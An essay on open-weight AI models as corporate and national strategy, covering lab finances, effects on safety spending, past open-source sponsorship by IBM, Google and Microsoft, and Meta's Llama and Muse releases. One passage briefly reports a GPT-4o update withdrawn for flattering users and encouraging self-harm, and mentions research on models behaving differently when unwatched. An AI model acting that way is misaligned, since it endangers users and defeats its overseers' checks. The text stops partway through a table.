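# Open-weight AI models as national strategy and their effect on safety spending at frontier labs

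## Open-weight models and how closed labs pay for safety work

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish such models, as do Meta and Nvidia in the United States. Closed labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to the models. That business also funds their research into making AI safe.

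Suppose a software firm pays a closed lab $1 million a year for a model that reads contracts, and then a model almost as good is released as a free download. The firm may switch, or it may stay and ask for a lower price. In both cases the lab collects less from this customer. The lab might cut the safety research that the lost income would have helped to pay for, or it might use investors' money to keep funding that research. It might also hurry its next model to regain its lead. Meanwhile, researchers outside the lab have gained a capable model to study.

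### What comes with a free model

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict text well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, modify it and keep it permanently.

Open source requires more than open weights. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves "open source" for releases that include training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the work. By that test, Alibaba's Qwen is open-weight and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source. Lambert sees a spectrum between the two and places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it, since Nvidia releases much but not all of their training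 data. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* instead treats openness as a threshold. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the code for training and for building the dataset, and either the data or enough detail to reproduce it. The dispute hardly matters for a closed lab's income, because a customer needs only the weights to stop paying for a closed model. It matters more to a researcher who wants to trace a model's behavior back to its training data.

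Licenses can add conditions. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT license, while Lambert notes that Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from inference services above a $20 million revenue threshold. A sponsor, meaning the state or company that pays to build a model it gives away, can therefore give most users the model for free and still require the largest hosts to negotiate terms.

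Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. It is measured in tokens, pieces of text that PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts at roughly three to four characters each. Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. For Opus, Anthropic charges five times as much. A model can process a whole prompt more or less at once but must produce its answer one token at a time, which ties up the chips for longer.

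Most businesses use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the lab's servers and receive answers. Because the weights never leave those servers, the lab can charge for each token, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw a faulty model. A rival can still acquire some of the model's ability without the weights by collecting its answers and training its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

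Free weights still cost money to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, a common level of compression, they fill about 1.4 terabytes and would require eighteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold them. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A user without such hardware can pay a hosting company, which buys or rents chips, loads the free weights and sells inference by the token.

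A company that hosts an open-weight model charges for computing and service, and doesn't need to recover the cost of training. Since any other host can run the same model, competition should commoditize it, pushing the price down towards the cost of supply. The hosted price limits what a closed lab can charge. If a host charges $1 per million tokens and a customer thinks the closed model's extra quality is worth $3, the closed lab can charge that customer at most $4. As open-weight models improve, the extra amount the customer will pay for the closed model shrinks.

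### Substitutes and complements

Butter and margarine are substitutes, so a shopper who takes one has less need of the other. Butter and bread are complements, which people buy together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. If a shop gave margarine away, it would sell less butter and probably more bread. A baker might gladly pay for the margarine, while the dairy would lose income through no fault of its own.

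An open-weight model is a substitute for a closed lab's model, since a customer can send the same contracts to either. It is also a complement to the hardware that chipmakers sell and cloud companies rent out, because every copy has to run on something and a cheaper model leaves the customer more to spend on hardware. Lambert says one reason big companies support open models is to "commoditize their complements", a strategy software companies used long before anyone applied it to AI.

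Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it. They also buy its models and compete with it, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A free model that takes customers from Anthropic could cost these companies money as investors but earn them money from renting out computing power.

### How money moves through a closed lab

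A closed lab earns revenue from subscriptions and from API tokens, which it sells directly or through resellers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The first charge against revenue is the cost of serving customers, mostly inference. The share left after that is the gross margin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances, used press reports to break down Anthropic's figures for 2025, and simple subtraction supplies the rest:

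| Anthropic in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 |
| Inference | −2.7 |
| Gross profit (a 40% margin) | 1.8 |
| Training and other research computing | −4.1 |
| Staff and everything else | −2.9 |
| Loss | −5.2 |

These were projections made near the end of the year, but audited revenue was close, at $4.6 billion. On these numbers, customers paid for their own inference and less than half of the research computing. Some of the other expenses are also needed to keep a model on sale. Epoch AI estimated that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company spent $4 billion on inference, $1 billion on the staff who ran the service and $0.5 billion on sales and marketing.

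Outside capital covers the gap between closed labs' revenue and their costs. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports relayed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. A lab with this kind of funding can lose sales for a long time before it runs out of money. But investors lend or buy shares because they expect profits later, and a free rival can weaken that expectation well before the lab's accounts show any effect.

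Anthropic's sales had grown substantially by 2026. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or $2.08 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing. Sacra, an investment research firm, warns against deriving a gross margin from that ratio, because the expense includes computing for purposes other than serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly add that the company's stock market filing gives neither the number of tokens it processed nor the cost of each, so outsiders cannot work out what Anthropic earns on a token.

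Spending on computing power is also hard to cut when sales disappoint. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 47% while its computing costs rose 77%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Expensive short-term capacity was the main cause, along with a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' charitable gifts. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, 70% of which, by value, cannot be cancelled. If its income drops, a lab with these commitments has to save elsewhere, and research programs and staff are easier to cut than signed contracts.

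The lab must then divide its rented computing power among inference for customers, safety research, and capability research, which aims to make models more able. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 were $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. In 2025 the split between research and development and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These figures combine capability and safety research.

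Money does not entirely determine this division, because chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an informal estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while supply was growing three- to fourfold. Under such a shortage, a lab can't sell the computing time it gives to safety experiments or use it to train its next model, so even a rich lab may give few chips to safety work. If customers left for free models, some chips would fall idle, and the lab could use them for research of either kind.

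### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending means the money, staff, computing power and deliberate delay that a lab uses to make its models safe. Delay counts because a lab that holds back a finished model for two months of testing gives up two months of sales, even though this loss doesn't appear as an expense.

Some safety spending at closed labs protects products already in use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual protections at these labs as changes to training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of acceptable-use rules. A classifier that runs on every request uses computing power each time, so an accountant could reasonably book it as a cost of serving customers. Other safety spending goes to alignment research, the study of how to make a model reliably pursue what its developers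 and users intend.

Alignment research is hard to separate from product work because customers want much the same thing. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The fault endangered people and made the product worse, so an engineer who spent a month preventing it could honestly report the time as either safety or product work. Few customers, by contrast, would pay extra for a study of whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest no one is watching. Commercial pressure is likely to affect these two kinds of work differently, and if a lab kept the first and dropped the second, a combined spending total would hide the change.

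A lab's legal form is of limited help in predicting how much it will spend on safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty permits the company to spend on safety at the expense of profit but does not set a budget, and a document written for investors is not the best place to look for one. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) judges that the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

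### Income, racing and access

The income effect is the change in safety spending that follows from a change in a closed lab's profits or its ability to raise capital. The effect is expected to be negative, and thin margins magnify it. If a lab with gross margin *m* cuts its price by a fraction *d* while volume and unit cost stay the same, its gross profit falls by the fraction *d*/*m*. At Anthropic's 2025 gross margin of 40%, a 10% price cut would have removed a quarter of gross profit, and the lab would have needed to sell a third more tokens to recover it. Cheaper AI attracts new uses, so sales might grow by more than that, which would make the income effect positive.

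How much a fall in revenue cuts the safety budget depends on how managers set that budget. If they give safety a fixed share of revenue, a 10% fall in revenue cuts the budget by 10%. If they give safety whatever remains after other bills, the budget could vanish. If they base the budget on the safety work a new model requires, and use investors' money to cover any shortfall, it might not change at all.

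The racing effect is the change in safety spending caused by a change in racing pressure, which is the incentive to develop faster or less carefully because a rival may get ahead. A good free model shortens the time during which a closed lab's own model is clearly better, so the lab may shorten its tests and move chips from safety to capability research. Closed labs also put racing pressure on one another, regardless of free models. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic believes its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. But free models could also reduce racing pressure. If competitors can soon download a model nearly equal to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, reaching the frontier first earns less, and investors may spend less on getting there quickly. A lab might even spend more on safety if its customers want reliability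 that free models don't offer.

The income and racing effects can look alike from outside. A lab that dissolves a safety team during a price war may have run short of money, or it may have had plenty and wanted those people to work on the next model. Its cash position and other hiring at the time offer some evidence of which explanation is right.

The access effect is the change in safety research outside closed labs that occurs when researchers can download capable models. With the weights, a university group can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat an experiment on the same system years later, much of which an API does not allow. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek's R1 as an example, saying it enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The group still has to pay for computing, and work on the largest models costs more than many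 academic groups can afford.

Downloads also create safety problems. Users can switch off a model's external filters or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer has no reliable way to recall the copies. Some outside research will go into addressing these problems. If closed labs come to rely on outside findings, they may also do less safety research themselves, so additional university research would partly replace work the labs had been paying for.

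## Why IBM and Google paid for free software

Software companies were paying for products they gave away long before anyone released an open-weight model. In December 2000 IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, announced that the company would spend $1 billion the next year on Linux, an operating system it did not own. Linux is open source, so anyone may copy it or change its code. Google later developed Android, a phone operating system, and let manufacturers install it without paying a license fee. Both companies expected to earn the money back on other products.

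### The complements argument

Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, gave the best-known explanation in *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He argued that large companies paid programmers to write free software because it was a complement of something else they sold.

IBM had already benefited from this strategy and been hurt by it. It built its first personal computer from standard parts and published the specifications, so other firms could make memory cards, printers and disk drives for it. Competition made these add-ons cheap, which increased demand for PCs. But Microsoft had licensed the operating system to IBM non-exclusively, and it sold the same software to companies that cloned IBM's machine. The PC became a commodity, while buyers still needed Microsoft's operating system. IBM later tried to regain control with a patented internal design and failed, according to Gwern's *Laws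 of Tech*, a catalogue of dozens of similar cases.

A small calculation shows how much such a strategy can be worth. Suppose a computer (A) and its operating system (B) are only used together, and neither costs anything to produce. At prices *pA* and *pB*, buyers take *Q* = 12 − *pA* − *pB* pairs. A's seller earns *pA*(12 − *pA* − *pB*), which is highest when *pA* is half of 12 − *pB*. B's seller follows the same rule, so each charges 4. They sell four pairs and earn 16 each.

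If B becomes free, A's seller earns the most by charging 6. It then sells six pairs and earns 36, while B's seller earns nothing. Buyers pay 6 for a pair instead of 8.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Pairs sold | A's seller earns | B's seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolists | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| B is free and as good as before | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| The free B is worth 2 less, and the old B stays on sale | 5 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

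A's seller gains 20 if B is free, so it would pay up to 20 to make that happen. It could instead buy the company that sells B. The merged company would also charge 6 for a pair and earn 36, but B's owners would want at least 16 to replace their lost income. Funding a free substitute is cheaper than buying the company if the substitute costs less than 16.

Buyers gain 10, which is the value they place on the pairs minus what they pay. After subtracting the 16 that B's seller loses, the total gain to everyone is 14. A sponsor might therefore rationally spend 18 on a change worth only 14 overall.

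These results assume that the free B is as good as the old one. If every buyer values the free B at 2 less, the old B's seller can stay in business by charging 2. The seller then earns 10, and the sponsor's gain falls from 20 to 9.

The sponsor must also keep its own market power. If another company sells an identical A, competition will push A's price to zero too, and buyers will get all the benefit. Spolsky thought Sun Microsystems was heading for this result. Sun made computers, so it had good reason to fund free software. But it also promoted Java, a system that lets one program run on any manufacturer's machine, which made Sun's hardware easier to replace. Sun later declined, and Oracle agreed to buy it in 2009.

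A company with nothing else to sell has even less protection. Stability AI paid for the development of image-generating models and released them, but few customers wanted its hosted service. According to Gwern, the gains went to competitors, hobbyists and companies that rented out cheap computing.

### When a company will pay

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, compare the profit a company gains on a complementary product with the profit it gives up by releasing its code. Releasing code is most tempting for a company that has little income to lose in the market for that code, because it is too small to compete there or has fallen far behind the leader.

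Other companies can benefit from the free product without helping to pay for it. Suppose two companies in different markets would each gain 20 from a free operating system that costs 25 to build. Neither would build it alone, but if they split the cost, they would gain 15 between them. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected corporate support for open source to remain limited unless the beneficiaries organized a consortium.

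Sponsors also have to decide how much control to keep. In 1998 Netscape released part of its web browser's code as Mozilla, and in the first year outside developers made only about two dozen postings. The code was so tangled that an outsider could hardly work on one part without disturbing the rest. Netscape had also proposed a license that would let it put outsiders' work into its proprietary products. It later gave up that right and began to restructure the code.

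Spolsky explained Netscape's release as a way to make browsers cheap and sell more server software, but admitted that its managers might simply have gone along with their developers. A complement is easy to find after the fact, so a better test is to ask what the sponsor sold, what income it risked and what it refused to give away.

### IBM's billion dollars

IBM sold computers, software and consulting, all of which could run on or alongside Linux. Wilcox (2000), in *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*, reported that about 1,500 IBM developers were already working on Linux. The director of IBM's Linux center told Computerworld that the budget covered salaries, training, research and marketing in every division, as well as support for open-source projects.

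The $1 billion may also have included work on other systems. In *IBM and Linux*, two industry analysts told Vaughan-Nichols that it covered a division that also developed AIX, IBM's proprietary operating system. IBM declined to break the figure down. The money is better understood as the cost of a sales campaign built around Linux than as a $1 billion gift to Linux.

IBM was putting AIX at risk, but AIX brought in only about $257 million in 1999, according to a market estimate cited in *Behind the Big Blue Wall* (Abreu, 2001). This fits Lerner and Tirole's account of a sponsor with little to lose in the market it makes free. IBM executives also told Abreu they did not want to miss another change in the industry. The company had clung to its mainframe business while PCs took over, and its losses had reached $8 billion by 1993.

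Free software could help IBM sell hardware, as one early sale shows. IBM persuaded Telia, a Scandinavian telephone company, to replace 70 Sun servers with a single IBM mainframe, in a deal worth $3 million according to Wilcox's report. Telia could get Linux for free but had to buy the mainframe from IBM. A Sun executive objected that the economics didn't work. IBM said a mainframe, which started at about $400,000, could be worthwhile for replacing as few as 20 Linux servers, but those servers cost $1,000 to $2,000 each, or at most $40,000 in total. IBM's case depended on what customers would save by running fewer machines.

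IBM also sold Linux support services, and in January 2001 it committed another $300 million to them over three years (Webster, 2001, *IBM to spend $300 million more on Linux*). A senior IBM executive said that sales of software and systems had recovered most of the $1 billion within the first year. Nobody outside the company could check this, because IBM published neither a breakdown of its spending nor the source of those sales.

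Gerstner named Sun, Microsoft and the storage company EMC as the last big defenders of proprietary computing. ZDNet's report of the speech, excerpted by LWN, described the investment as partly an attempt to slow IBM's competitors. But IBM still sold many products that used Windows, and its Linux director said this business was "much, much larger" than its Linux business.

IBM had no formal control over Linux. The Linux license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes, so IBM could not turn the system into a private product, which reassured its rivals. Hewlett-Packard's open-source strategist told Vaughan-Nichols that the license let HP and IBM work together, which they had rarely done well before. IBM, HP, Intel and NEC jointly funded a laboratory where Linux developers could test their code on expensive machines. Lerner and Tirole thought this kind of consortium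 would limit free-riding.

IBM was less generous with software it could sell at a high price. Linux Today thought the company was unlikely to open-source DB2, its database. In 2005 IBM pledged 500 patents, but only to open-source developers using approved licenses (Wagner, 2005, *IBM Pledges Patents to Open Source*). Its software revenue reached $22.5 billion in 2010, according to Silicon UK's *IBM*. In 2013 it promised another $1 billion for Linux, to adapt the system to IBM's own Power servers, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux*.

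### Google and Android

Google earns most of its money from advertising, and people see more of its ads when they use the web more. Cheap phones with good browsers therefore complement its business. Gwern gives the same explanation for Google's spending on free fonts and faster internet protocols.

Google also had a defensive reason to want its own phone operating system. In the early 2000s, most people reached its search page through Microsoft's browser. Former Microsoft employees later recalled informal talk of redirecting anyone who typed "Google" to Microsoft's own search engine. Microsoft never did it, partly because antitrust cases had made the company cautious. A company that controlled phone software might have had the same opportunity to divert Google's users.

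Google bought the startup behind Android in 2005 and kept paying to develop the system. It has not published a separate budget for Android. In January 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android's code, told a US court that the system had produced $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit. Those figures would imply costs of about $9 billion. Although they came from an opposing lawyer, they suggest that Google spent much more than IBM's first billion.

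Microsoft had charged phone makers for Windows, which was hard to keep doing when Android was free. It dropped the fee for phones and small tablets in 2014, and the next year it wrote off $7.6 billion, mostly on the phone business it had bought from Nokia. Phone makers also struggled. They no longer had to develop or license an operating system, but neither did their competitors. According to reporting that Gwern quotes, car executives now cite phone makers as a warning of what happens to companies that supply interchangeable hardware while others profit from the software.

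Google kept much more control than IBM did. Android's basic code is open, but the Play app store and Google's other main apps are proprietary, and manufacturers need a license to install them. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 after finding that it had required manufacturers that wanted the Play store to preinstall its search app and browser, and had prevented them from selling devices with unapproved versions of Android. Amazon used the free code without Google's apps for its Fire tablets, but it had to supply its own app store.

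The same reasoning applies to AI. Gwern notes that companies that sell advertising or hardware, such as Meta and Nvidia, have released many models, while companies that sell access to models have released fewer.

### How Windows could survive a free rival

In the calculation above, a free product of equal quality immediately wipes out the old seller's income. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) presents a mathematical model of a slower contest, in which Windows starts ahead and Linux is always free.

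In each period, a new group of users chooses either Linux or Windows. Each system becomes more valuable as it gains users, because users report faults and outside developers write programs for it. Linux improves more with each additional user than Windows does. The effect of past users fades at a steady rate.

Suppose new users think Windows is worth more than Linux by amounts spread evenly from $0 to $80. If Microsoft cared only about immediate profit, it would charge $40 and sell to half of them. The other half would take Linux, which would improve faster, and eventually nobody would pay for Windows. If Microsoft thinks ahead, it charges less than $40, giving up some profit now to keep more users and preserve the advantage that lets it charge for Windows.

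With this strategy Windows can survive even if Linux improves much faster, although Microsoft earns less than it would as a monopolist. But Windows may not survive if the effect of past users fades too quickly, because even giving it away may not keep enough users to preserve its lead. Microsoft is also more likely to have to leave the market if it faces a fixed development cost in every period.

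A free rival does not necessarily leave society better off. Buyers benefit from lower prices and a second system, but outside developers then divide their work between the two. In some versions of the model, the loss from dividing that work is larger than the benefits.

### Governments as sponsors

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat showed that a government can drive Microsoft out of the market by committing enough of its offices to Linux, if those offices would otherwise have bought Windows. The policy can also make society worse off if Linux has less potential than Windows.

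The study covered 22 countries, ten of which had government organizations promoting open source. After adjusting for income and software piracy, those ten had about three more Linux server shipments for every 100 Windows shipments than the others. This is weak evidence that the policies worked, since governments may have promoted Linux where it was already popular. The coding of countries was also rough, recording no government promotion or use of open source in China even though the Chinese Academy of Sciences had helped create Red Flag Linux.

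State-backed investors supported the company that developed Red Flag, an operating system meant to reduce China's dependence on Microsoft. But many Chinese users could already get Windows almost for free. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, described seeing pirated copies on sale in a Beijing bookstore for $2.50. Microsoft earned nothing from these copies, but they increased the number of Windows users, which gave developers more reason to write programs for it. In a comparison of 45 countries, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat found less Linux use where piracy was higher, although the result was only marginally significant. The company that developed Red Flag closed in 2014.

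Procurement rules are a less direct form of sponsorship. Government purchases give companies and programmers a reason to work on open source without the state having to fund a particular product. Ecuador, for example, ranks open-source software first in a fixed order of preference and requires public bodies to justify buying anything else.

To save money, the French government directed its departments in September 2012 to favor open source. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) examines whether the directive also led people in France to write more open-source code.

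The study used about 62 million contributions made between 2009 and 2016 to GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code. Nagle compared the change in France after the directive with the change in 20 other European countries. He also built a "synthetic France" from a weighted mix of those countries. Before the directive, the real France averaged 20,656 contributions a month and the synthetic one 20,659, so a later gap would suggest the policy had an effect.

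After the directive, programmers in France made at least 49,659 more contributions a month than expected, or nearly 600,000 a year. An additional 67 to 245 people a month contributed for the first time. Contributions rose during and outside working hours, so not all of the increase was work assigned by employers.

Italy had adopted a similar law one month earlier, but officials largely ignored it. Nagle found no clear increase there, which makes it less likely that a general European trend explains the French result. Still, only France put its law into practice, and something else may have changed there at the same time.

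Nagle estimated that hiring programmers to write the extra code would have cost about $20 million a year. He counted each contribution as a single line, calculated that a month's contributions would have taken 215 months of work, and applied an average US salary. Counting one line per contribution probably understates the amount of code, but the estimate measures what the code would have cost to write, not how useful it was.

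Since anyone could use that code, Nagle also looked for benefits that stayed in France. He estimated that the directive increased the number of new IT companies by 9% to 18% a year and IT employment by 6.6% to 14%. He also found that software patents fell by 5% to 16%, which might mean less innovation or less interest in patents. The evidence connecting the directive to these outcomes is weaker than the evidence on contributions, and the study did not measure how much income proprietary software companies lost.

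France has since gone further. A 2026 directive covers operating systems, cloud services and AI platforms for an estimated 2.5 million civil servants, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the policy. The government now aims to rely less on foreign suppliers. The think tank says the government has published no evidence that the change will make civil servants more productive.

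### What happened to the incumbents

Microsoft cut prices where Linux was a serious alternative. Some early netbooks (small, cheap laptops) came with Linux. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was receiving less than $15 for each copy of Windows on a netbook, compared with $50 to $60 on an ordinary PC. This resembles Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, in which the company accepts a lower price to avoid losing users.

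The company as a whole did well. In its 2000 financial year it had revenue of about $23 billion, operating profit of $11 billion and research and development spending of $3.8 billion. Ten years later the figures were $62.5 billion, $24.1 billion and $8.7 billion. Operating profit fell from 48% to 39% of revenue and research spending from 16% to 14%, but the research budget more than doubled.

Factors other than Linux also affected these figures. Microsoft had expanded into less profitable businesses such as game consoles, and its main products were still well protected from competition. Spolsky pointed out that even free office software was expensive to adopt if employees had to learn new habits and convert their files. He preferred Mozilla's features but kept using another browser because he was used to one of its keyboard shortcuts.

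Sun had less protection. Its revenue fell from about $18 billion in 2001 to $11 billion in 2009, while customers moved to cheaper servers that often ran Linux. It also lost many customers when the internet boom collapsed. Research and development spending fell less, from about $2 billion to $1.6 billion, as Sun tried to protect its ability to make new products, but the company still lost its independence.

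Netscape charged companies to use its browser, but Microsoft gave them Internet Explorer for free. One of Netscape's founders said that this "undercut that whole business". Microsoft funded the free browser to protect Windows, because Netscape's browser might have made the choice of operating system less important.

Gwern argues that companies in a commoditized market earn too little to fund research that might threaten the dominant company. This can hurt the dominant company too. Apple, for example, had to lend suppliers money to develop materials it wanted. Microsoft is a poor example because it kept large profits elsewhere. A closed lab that earns almost all its income from models would be more like Netscape or Sun. Even Sun's record is an uncertain guide to safety spending, because much of its research was necessary to create new products, while some safety research is not.

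### Where AI models differ

A free AI model is much more expensive to create than the first version of Linux was. Linus Torvalds released a system of a few tens of thousands of lines of code and invited other programmers to improve it. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research computing in 2025, about four times IBM's entire Linux budget for 2001, without adjusting for inflation. A sponsor can spend less if it accepts staying behind the frontier, but it still needs a large amount of computing before it can release anything useful.

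The sponsor of an open-weight model also has to keep replacing it. Suppose a free product costs 50 to develop and increases the sponsor's profit by 20 a year. If the product stays competitive for ten years with little maintenance, the sponsor earns four times its investment. If a better product replaces it after one year, the sponsor loses 30. Code that IBM added to Linux could remain useful for many years, while an AI model may lose most of its commercial value when the next one appears.

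Volunteers can cover less of this cost. Lerner and Tirole found that open-source projects work best when people can divide them into small, separate tasks. A programmer can fix one fault in Linux, use the improvement at work and gain a reputation for it. Training a large model is a single, coordinated process that requires thousands of chips. People can adapt the finished model, but there is no established way to combine thousands of these adaptations into a better general model, so the sponsor has to pay for most of the next version.

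Closed labs may also have less protection than Microsoft had. A company that uses a model through an API can often test another by changing a few lines of code, without retraining staff or replacing other software. In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, Windows was most vulnerable when past users did little to preserve its lead. Closed labs could be vulnerable in a similar way, although their models improve mainly through spending on research and training, and they can regain customers by releasing a better model.

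Linux would have continued without IBM, because other companies and volunteers also maintained it. If the sponsor of an open-weight model stops paying, users can keep the last version, but it will soon fall behind newer models. Closed labs will then face less pressure to keep their prices low, unless another sponsor pays for a successor.

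## Meta's open models from Llama to Muse

Meta began giving away AI models in 2023, stopped, and started again in 2026. The company is a useful test of the complements argument because it earns nearly all its money from advertising. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, put Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Until 2026, Meta sold almost no access to its models, so it had few sales to lose by giving them away. Cheaper AI could also help it keep people on Facebook and Instagram and offer advertisers better tools.

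### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta opened its Llama 2 model to commercial users in July 2023. Llama 3 and 3.1 followed, and downloads passed 600 million, according to *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, explained the policy in a public letter in July 2024.

He did not want Meta to depend on a rival's platform. The NZ Herald reported that he compared closed AI models to Apple, which sets rules and charges fees for apps on its phones. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the next year.

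This is a good reason to build a model but a weaker reason to give it away, since a private model would also have freed Meta from a supplier's rules. Zuckerberg argued that Llama would fall behind unless outside developers built tools around it. He also expected their work to save Meta money. Meta had already published designs for its servers and data centers, and he said it had saved billions of dollars when suppliers standardized on them.

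He added that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for a company that sells access to models (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This is close to Lerner and Tirole's condition for releasing code.

Meta also needed models for its own products, so it would have paid for much of the training anyway. Suppose a model costs 10 to train and is worth 15 inside Meta's apps. If releasing it costs 1 more and brings improvements worth 2, Meta should release it, even though those improvements alone would not cover the cost of training. But if Meta could sell access to the model and would lose 3 in sales by releasing it, it should keep the weights private.

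The Llama license protected Meta's main business. Meta let anyone copy, modify and distribute the models without paying royalties, except that any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out had to ask for permission. The few companies above that limit included some that competed with Meta for people's attention and for advertising.

Zuckerberg also argued that open models were safer because researchers could examine them and because governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to stop people who misused the models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, told Time that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use Llama too.

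### Why Meta closed its models

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. The company had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite hundreds of millions of Llama downloads, which weakened the argument that outside developers would improve its models. Those developers had made Llama easier to use, but Meta still had to train the next version itself.

Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The next month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released. He cited safety, but the company was also changing its business plan. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta began to favor models it could keep proprietary and charge for.

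The group's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 without downloadable weights. It led some health and image-related tests but trailed in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama* from DeepLearning.AI. In July Meta began selling access to an updated version through an API. Releasing weights openly could now reduce Meta's model sales, so one of Zuckerberg's main reasons for openness no longer fully applied.

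Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centers and their equipment, also rose from $17.01 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $31.08 billion a year later, or from 37% to 52% of advertising revenue. Free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell from $8.55 billion to $784 million over the same period. This may be why Meta might have wanted its models to earn money directly. The figures include computing for advertising and other services, so they don't show what a Muse model costs.

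Meta's pricing also partly resembles its advertising business. In August 2026 it charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, or $0.10 and $0.20 on a "contributor" plan, according to Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026). The investor Tunguz interprets the cheaper plan as customers giving up privacy for a discount, much as Facebook's users get a free service in return for data about their behavior.

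### The return to open weights

On August 10, 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, under a "permissive" license (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

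Meta released those weights nine weeks later, on October 15, as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. Meta reported running it on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the new license lets developers adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. This revenue limit affects companies that might undercut Meta's own API, whereas Llama's user limit mainly affected other large consumer platforms. The license also bans military and critical infrastructure uses.

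Meta kept its best model, Muse Wonder, closed. It introduced the model on October 12 (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). Three days later, it called the older Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, which it could not have said if Muse Wonder's weights had been available. Meta also does not appear to have released weights for Muse Ember, a low-cost model it added by early November.

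| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | 2023 to 2025 | Downloadable, with a limit on very large platforms |
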